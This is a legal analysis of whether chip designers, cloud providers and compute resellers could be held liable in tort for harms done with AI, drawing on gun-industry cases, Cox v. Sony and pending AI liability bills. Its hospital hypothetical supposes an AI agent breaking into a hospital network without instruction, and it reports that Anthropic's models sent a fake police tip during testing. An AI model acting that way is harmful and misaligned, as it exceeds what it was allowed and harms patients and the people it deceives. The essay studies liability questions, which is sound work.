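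The record companies argued that Cox kept known infringers for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay (Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*, 2026). A manager responsible for handling piracy had told his team to "F the DMCA", the law that protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they deal with repeat infringers (Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*). In 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages in 2024 but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

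All nine justices voted to reverse that finding. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is responsible for its subscribers' illegal copying only if it intended them to use its service that way, as Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, and it was not liable merely because it knew about the infringement and did too little to stop it.

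Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. She believed other forms of liability for helping an infringer should remain available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

*Cox* makes it harder to argue that continued service is by itself participation. The Court's decision in Mexico's case had left some doubt about whether a supplier is liable if it receives a specific warning about a customer and keeps selling on the usual terms. Cox received a great many warnings and was still not liable, at least under copyright law. A cloud provider can now rely on the decision directly if it is accused of contributing to a customer's infringement, for instance by renting machines to a company that trained a model on pirated books. The law firm Knobbe Martens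 also expects the decision to matter for generative AI services.

The decision is less helpful to a provider outside copyright. The Court was defining when one company is liable for another's infringement, which depends on intent, and did not consider whether Cox had been careless. The facts also differ, since a notice to Cox identified an internet connection that a whole family or dormitory might share, and cutting it off would have punished people who had copied nothing. A customer renting thousands of accelerators is normally a single business with a contract and an account manager, so a warning about it is much easier to investigate.

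Export law is also stricter than the copyright rule in *Cox*. A company may not sell, transfer or service a controlled chip if it knows that someone has exported that chip illegally, even if it did not intend the violation. Awareness of a high probability that this has happened counts as knowledge. If a buyer in Malaysia asks a server company for a repair, and the company sees from the machine's data that it is running in Shenzhen, the company cannot justify the repair by saying it did not intend the smuggling.

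## Would the gun cases' rules work for compute sellers?

A lawyer who wanted to carry the gun cases over to compute sellers could argue as follows:

1. Selling a lawful product is not in itself a wrong.
2. It can be a wrong to sell it with too little care about foreseeable diversion, or to promote its misuse.
3. Compute sellers can foresee and prevent some misuse of what they sell.
4. So compute sellers should be liable for the harm that results when they carelessly fail to prevent it.

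Courts have mostly accepted the first premise for guns, and it is even easier to accept for accelerators, which have many harmless uses. People who think that nobody should train the largest AI models may reject it. But they object to the sale itself, as the Sandy Hook families objected to selling AR-15s to civilians, and a legislature is better placed than a jury to act on that objection.

The second premise is good law only in some states and on some facts. In *Hamilton*, New York's highest court found that gun makers had no duty where they knew only that trafficking was common, but it did not rule out a duty where a maker has reason to know that a particular distributor supplies traffickers. Connecticut's highest court allowed a claim over advertising. PLCAA does not cover chips, so plaintiffs would not need to fit its exceptions. But the premise is well supported only where the seller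 had reason to distrust a particular buyer or middleman, or had itself encouraged misuse.

The third premise is true but incomplete. A server company can ask which data center will house 2,400 accelerators, and a cloud provider can suspend an account, but neither can tell from the order what the customer's model will do.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion needs more support, because "misuse" in the third premise covers more than diversion in the second. Much of the harm people fear from AI would come from models that lawful customers trained on chips they were entitled to use.

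The argument also requires an injured person who can sue, such as someone shot with a trafficked pistol. A smuggled accelerator usually goes into a data center in China, and the immediate harm is to American export policy, which the government protects with fines and prosecutions. So although the smuggling cases contain the best evidence of what sellers could have noticed, they will seldom produce a plaintiff.

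### Three suppliers and an injured patient

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down. A patient suffers brain damage because her doctors cannot see her scans in time. She has a stronger negligence claim than the hospital, since courts often reject such claims when the losses are purely financial. Whom she can sue depends on which of three possible sources supplied the agent's computing power.

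- A chip designer sold accelerators to a server maker, which sold the finished servers to a front company for a gang of extortionists. The gang ran the agent on them.
- A cloud provider rented 50,000 accelerators for a year to a well-known AI developer. The developer trained a model and sold access to it, and a customer's agent attacked the hospital although nobody had told it to.
- A reseller rented out a few dozen accelerators to a customer who gave the name of a shell company, paid in cryptocurrency and would not describe its plans. The customer was the gang, running a model that anyone can download.

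| | Chip designer | Cloud provider | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law duty | Unlikely without a warning about this server maker or buyer | Uncertain; it has control, but little reason for suspicion | Likely in many states |
| Negligent entrustment | No | Only if it knew the developer was reckless | Possible, given several warning signs |
| Marketing | No, unless it promoted misuse | No, unless it promoted misuse | Possible if it advertised to criminals |
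| Aiding and abetting | No | No | Only if it meant to help the gang |
| Reasonable-controls statute | Perhaps, if it must check its buyers' customers | Probably complied | Probably violated |
| Proof of causation | Very hard | Hard | Easiest of the three, though other hosts could have served the gang |

The chip designer is in roughly the same position as the gun makers in Mexico's suit. It never dealt with the gang, and nothing suggests that it knew the gang existed. If officials had written to it three times about this server maker's customers and it had kept shipping, the patient would have something like the claim that *Hamilton* left open.

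She would still have to trace the chips. Unlike a bullet or a piece of a missile, a chip used in an attack over the internet isn't left at the scene. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login has been stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. If the police seized the gang's servers, serial numbers might lead back to the server maker. Otherwise the patient's lawyers would probably never contact the chip designer.

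The cloud provider keeps its machines and can switch them off, so while the developer is still using them, it can hardly argue that the product was out of its control. The New York judges wanted a defendant "realistically in a position to prevent the wrongs", and a cloud provider is in that position during training. The patient would have difficulty naming what a careful provider would have done differently. This provider verified its customer's identity, checked the payments and was truthfully told that the customer was training an AI model.

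Aiding and abetting fails here because a provider cannot be an accomplice if there is no principal offender. In the gun cases, somebody had clearly committed a crime. The main American hacking law requires intent, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, and intent is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. In an ordinary negligence suit, though, the lack of a criminal would help the patient, because the provider could not argue that a stranger's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation.

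The reseller most resembles Badger Guns, because it dealt with the gang directly, saw several warning signs and could easily have asked for identification. A negligent entrustment claim is still uncertain, because the patient must show that the reseller knew or should have known that this customer was likely to do harm, and many honest people prefer not to give their names. A shell company, an untraceable payment and a refusal to answer questions are together much better evidence than anonymity alone. An accomplice claim would probably fail if the reseller was equally lax about checking all its customers, as Twitter was with its users.

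No state has a reasonable-controls statute for compute. If a state copied New York's gun law and required compute sellers to take reasonable steps to avoid supplying traffickers and criminals, the reseller would clearly risk liability, but the cloud provider would not, because a law aimed at dangerous buyers would not cover sales to a buyer who passes every check. A legislature could also require providers to review their customers' safety practices. It would then be regulating AI developers through their compute providers, and would have to explain why it did not regulate the developers directly.

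### Does anyone advertise compute the way Remington advertised rifles?

Large compute sellers mostly advertise speed, price and reliability. A slogan about training models faster may encourage haste, but it does not suggest using a model against anyone, unlike the gun ad that told "forces of opposition" to bow down.

Promises of privacy are a more plausible target. Some cloud providers promise that not even their own staff can read what a customer is running. Criminals may like this promise, but so do hospitals and banks, which have legal duties to keep their data secret. A court that treated the promise as an invitation to crime would penalize a feature that makes most customers safer.

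The nearest parallel is so-called bulletproof hosting, in which companies rent out servers and make it known that they will ignore complaints and takedown requests. In February 2025 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned one such host, Zservers, a Russian company that it said had advertised on cybercriminal forums. These hosts rent out ordinary servers, but a reseller of AI accelerators could advertise in the same way. A victim would then have a better marketing case than the plaintiffs in *Lowy*, because the criminal would have bought the service directly from the company whose advertisement he answered. The victim might still be unable to collect an American judgment from a company in Russia.

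### A lawful customer with a bad record

Most of the gun rules, including background checks, straw-purchase laws and codes for dealers, separate people who may have a gun from people who may not. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, is a lawful buyer. The accelerators were designed for customers like this, and a know-your-customer check will confirm that the developer is who it claims to be.

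Negligent entrustment is the exception, because it has always covered more than criminals. If a clerk rents a car to a licensed driver knowing that he has wrecked three rental cars this year, the company may be liable for the fourth crash. The Restatement's version of the rule covers people likely to use a thing dangerously because of youth, inexperience "or otherwise", which could include a developer known to be reckless.

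The form of the transaction also makes negligent entrustment easier to apply to cloud providers. The Texas Supreme Court has held that a sale cannot be negligent entrustment, but a cloud provider rents out its machines and can take them back. Some providers have also invested in their customers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. These providers have more ways than an ordinary supplier to learn about a developer's practices, and more money at stake if they act on what they learn.

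A general warning about AI is weak evidence that a compute provider knew a particular developer was reckless. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had resigned partly because those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) quotes him and reports that alarm about AI grew after he spoke. A provider that has read this can hardly claim to be unaware of the danger, but Coxon was describing a whole industry. If a provider treated his statement as proof of recklessness, it would have to stop serving every frontier developer, and the plaintiff would again be objecting to the sale itself.

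A specific incident is better evidence. The following month, according to Stanciuc, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. But a rule that made providers drop customers after such disclosures would discourage developers from making them. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the same danger inside companies, which may avoid investigating or recording risks for fear that the records will later prove negligence.

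A plausible entrustment claim would need worse facts than these. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can break into hospital networks. The developer's safety staff write a memo advising against release, and somebody sends it to the cloud provider. The developer releases the model anyway and runs it on the provider's machines. The provider now has specific information about a specific customer and can still act.

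The provider would not have a complete defense just because disaster remained very unlikely. Lending a car to a drunk driver is careless because he is likely to drive dangerously, even though he is unlikely to kill anyone on a given night. But while people agree about what dangerous driving is, they don't agree about how much risk makes it dangerous to train or release an AI model.

### A fifty-million-dollar precaution

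Learned Hand's formula requires a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) lists the same three considerations in its account of how tort law might apply to AI.

Take the cloud provider with 50,000 accelerators, and suppose that it could pause each large training run for three weeks while outside experts reviewed the developer's safety tests. If an accelerator rents for $2 an hour, the idle machines cost

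50,000 × $2 × 24 × 21 ≈ $50 million

which is B, leaving aside the experts' fees. Let L be $1 trillion, the loss from a very large AI disaster. The review is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than

$50 million / $1 trillion = 1 in 20,000

Suppose two expert witnesses agree that a review would prevent one in ten such disasters, but disagree about how likely a disaster is. All these numbers are invented.

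| | Chance of disaster per run | Reduction from the review (P) | P × L | Is skipping the review negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Yes; the benefit is twenty times the cost |
| Unworried expert | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | No; the cost is fifty times the benefit |

The verdict depends on which expert the jurors believe, and they would have little evidence to help them decide. Researchers could count the guns that police traced to Badger before and after it changed its practices, but no disaster of this size has happened, so there is nothing comparable to count. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on reforming AI liability, says that few if any quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk exist. If a disaster did happen, the jurors would be judging how likely it had been when they already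 knew it had occurred, and they would probably side with the worried expert whether or not she had been right.

The dispute matters less when the precaution is cheap. Suppose the provider could instead spend $50,000 on reading the developer's existing test results before a run, and that this was a tenth as effective as the full review. It would still be worth $100,000 by the unworried expert's numbers. A jury could therefore find a provider careless for ignoring documents it already had without first settling how dangerous AI is, but it would have to settle that question before it could fairly fault a provider for forgoing a long pause.

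### Suppliers of sound parts

Compute sellers could reply that they supply a general-purpose part and somebody else decides what to make with it. Product liability law has a rule for such companies, the component-supplier doctrine. Under the version in the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, a component's supplier is liable for harm done by the finished product only if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product's design and the integration made the product defective.

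In the best-known cases, a Texas company called Vitek bought DuPont's Teflon and made it into jaw implants, which broke down in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont, although each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon. The courts mostly ruled for DuPont because Teflon itself was sound and had hundreds of uses, and because a supplier that had to become an expert in every customer's product could not sell to many customers.

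That reasoning protects the chip designer well. The designer's engineers may help a customer connect thousands of accelerators, but this affects how fast a model trains, not whether it will attack a hospital. The same reasoning gives the cloud provider a fair answer to anyone who says the provider should have corrected the developer's work.

The doctrine is less useful against a complaint about distribution. DuPont's customer was a real medical company making a lawful product. The patient who sues the reseller complains that it rented machines to somebody who hid his identity, not that it should have designed a better agent. The reseller needs no expertise in AI to see the merit of that complaint.

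*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article that draws lessons for AI from the law on component suppliers, proposes that courts weigh several factors together, including the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures are most efficient, whether a supplier should foresee specific uses and risks, and how far each company participated in the outcome. By these standards, responsibility for a model's behavior belongs mainly to its developer. The seller's only advantage is in knowing who the customer is, and it doesn't always have that advantage.

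### Customers who go elsewhere

A seller that turns a customer away may only send it to a competitor. When Badger stopped selling cheap pistols, other Milwaukee shops made up part of the difference. A compute seller will therefore argue that its carelessness didn't change what happened to the victim.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the order. A customer refused a few dozen accelerators can probably rent some from another company the same afternoon. Few companies can supply 50,000 in one place, and a developer that lost such a cluster might wait months for another. This is a problem for plaintiffs, because the customers who would find it hardest to go elsewhere are mostly well-known developers whom sellers have little reason to refuse, while suspicious customers can often manage with small rentals.

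Large orders from obscure buyers are the exception. A middleman who wants thousands of accelerators and will not name the final user is suspicious and hard to supply, so one careful seller can accomplish a lot. Smugglers place orders like this, which is a good argument for enforcing export controls strictly. It is a weaker argument for private lawsuits, because smuggling rarely injures anyone who can sue.

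A statute covering all sellers would reduce the problem, because a customer refused by one company would face the same questions at the next. Such a statute would also have reduced the problem for Smith & Wesson in 2000.

### Disasters that no company could pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $100 billion loses everything whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think enormous damages unfair. Hyperdimensional's essay argues that managers tend not to think about such extreme losses.

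Weil has proposed a way around this. When a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages to cover the disaster it risked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident of a similar kind. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion. To make the company face that loss in advance, a court would have to charge

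(0.001 × $1 trillion) / 0.1 = $10 billion

each time the smaller accident happened. The company would then have a reason to prevent the disaster even though it could never pay for one.

The idea is ingenious, but the award depends on the same small probability that the two experts disagreed about. The award may also be unconstitutional. In 2003 the Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the plaintiff's actual loss, and this award would be a thousand times the loss. The method also does nothing about a disaster that comes without a warning accident first.

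Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would have to assess the risk before anyone took it. This rule would suit compute sellers fairly well. A cloud provider is poorly qualified to judge a model, but it can ask for an insurance certificate before renting out a cluster, much as a car rental company can ask for proof of coverage. But insurers normally cap what they will pay, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the most extreme AI risks may be impossible to insure.

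The nuclear industry is a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of nuclear plants must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and the coverage extends to their suppliers. Victims of an accident don't have to work out whether the operator or the maker of a valve was more at fault. But the act also limits the industry's total liability, so the damage from the very worst accidents could still exceed what the industry has to pay.

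### Should the developer pay instead?

If the law must hold one company responsible for a model's harm, the developer looks like the natural choice. Economists often begin from an argument associated with Ronald Coase, that this choice matters little if everyone involved can bargain cheaply. A cloud provider that had to pay for disasters its customers caused would raise its prices, require insurance or make developers promise to reimburse it. Companies already divide risk by contract in this way. According to Hyperdimensional's essay, cloud companies routinely indemnify low-risk uses of their services, meaning they agree to cover certain losses.

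Bargaining fails when someone in the chain is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay damages or too well hidden to be made to pay. No contract with the extortionists will make them careful, because they expect never to pay. That is an argument for holding a richer supplier liable, since the supplier at least has a reason to prevent the harm. When everyone can pay, it is simpler to sue whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost.

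This gives fairly clear, though limited, answers for the three suppliers. The reseller should be liable if it was careless, because it can be made to pay and the gang cannot. The well-known developer can compensate an injured patient and can do far more than its cloud provider to make the model safe, so the provider should usually not be liable. The chip designer has money but little power over the outcome.

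The answers are harder to accept for a trillion-dollar disaster. The developer is also judgment-proof, and some of the largest compute sellers are worth more than the developer. Their wealth would be a reason to make them pay, but it has nothing to do with how carefully they sold compute. Holding them liable because they are rich would make them liable for the sale itself, which would contradict the first premise of the argument.

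It would also favor the biggest sellers, which can spread a large loss across many customers. Small resellers might respond by keeping their assets in one company and doing business through another. Badger Guns started over with each new owner, and a reseller that rents its machines and has no shop could do so faster.

### Would Congress protect compute sellers?

Congress has often shielded an industry from liability after lawsuits threatened it, and sometimes before. Hyperdimensional's essay lists COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers among the technologies that have had liability waivers. DuPont won most of its cases over the jaw implants but still stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and in 1998 Congress protected suppliers of such materials from most suits. Congress passed PLCAA less than seven years after the first big verdict against gun makers. A large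 award against a chipmaker could well lead to a similar law, particularly if the company said it was losing ground to China.

In late 2026, by contrast, the Trump administration favored liability, at least for developers. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The word "creators" suggests that he may not have meant compute sellers that build no models.

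The bills before Congress have a similar focus. A proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. If the CLAIM Act became law, the injured patient would have less reason to sue the cloud provider, because she could recover from the developer without proving carelessness.

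A compute seller could still meet the definitions in one of these laws. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would make developers liable for defective designs and failures to warn. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product, and a deployer as someone who uses or operates one, including for a third party. A company that only rents out machines would probably be neither, since its customer operates the model. Several large cloud providers host a developer's model and sell access to it under their own names, which makes them look much more like deployers.

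Some proposals would grant immunity to companies other than compute sellers. The RISE Act of 2025, whose text appears on congress.wiki, would protect AI developers from some claims over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors use their products. It would override state law on those claims, with exceptions for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, but it would not directly benefit compute sellers.

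Preemption may matter more to compute sellers. A June draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Those laws might include a state's reasonable-controls statute for compute, depending on what counts as development. Senate negotiators also discussed a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on developers, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

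The effect of such a law would depend heavily on whether it also overrode ordinary negligence claims. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) says that the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would not displace generally applicable law such as the common law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) likewise says that the draft's savings clause could leave substantial room for general state laws. PLCAA blocked most judge-made claims but left room for statutes written about guns. A law that overrode state AI statutes but preserved the common law would do roughly the reverse. Compute sellers would be protected from a New York-style controls law but still exposed to a suit like the one the Ukrainians brought in Dallas.

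EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability. The next Congress therefore looks unlikely to give compute sellers broad immunity, though a president who prefers lawsuits to regulation might sign a narrower immunity into law as part of a deal.

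One narrower protection would be a safe harbor, under which a seller that ran specified checks on its customers could not be sued for negligence over what those customers did. That would spare sellers the uncertainty that gun makers face in New York, where a company learns what "reasonable" means only after a jury has decided. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of conditional shields, because a company that has met the listed requirements has little reason to do more. The objection is serious for AI developers, whose safety methods are still changing quickly. It is weaker for customer checks, which banks have been making for decades. But smugglers adapt too, and a list written before anyone had thought of dummy servers would not have included a test of whether the machines were real.
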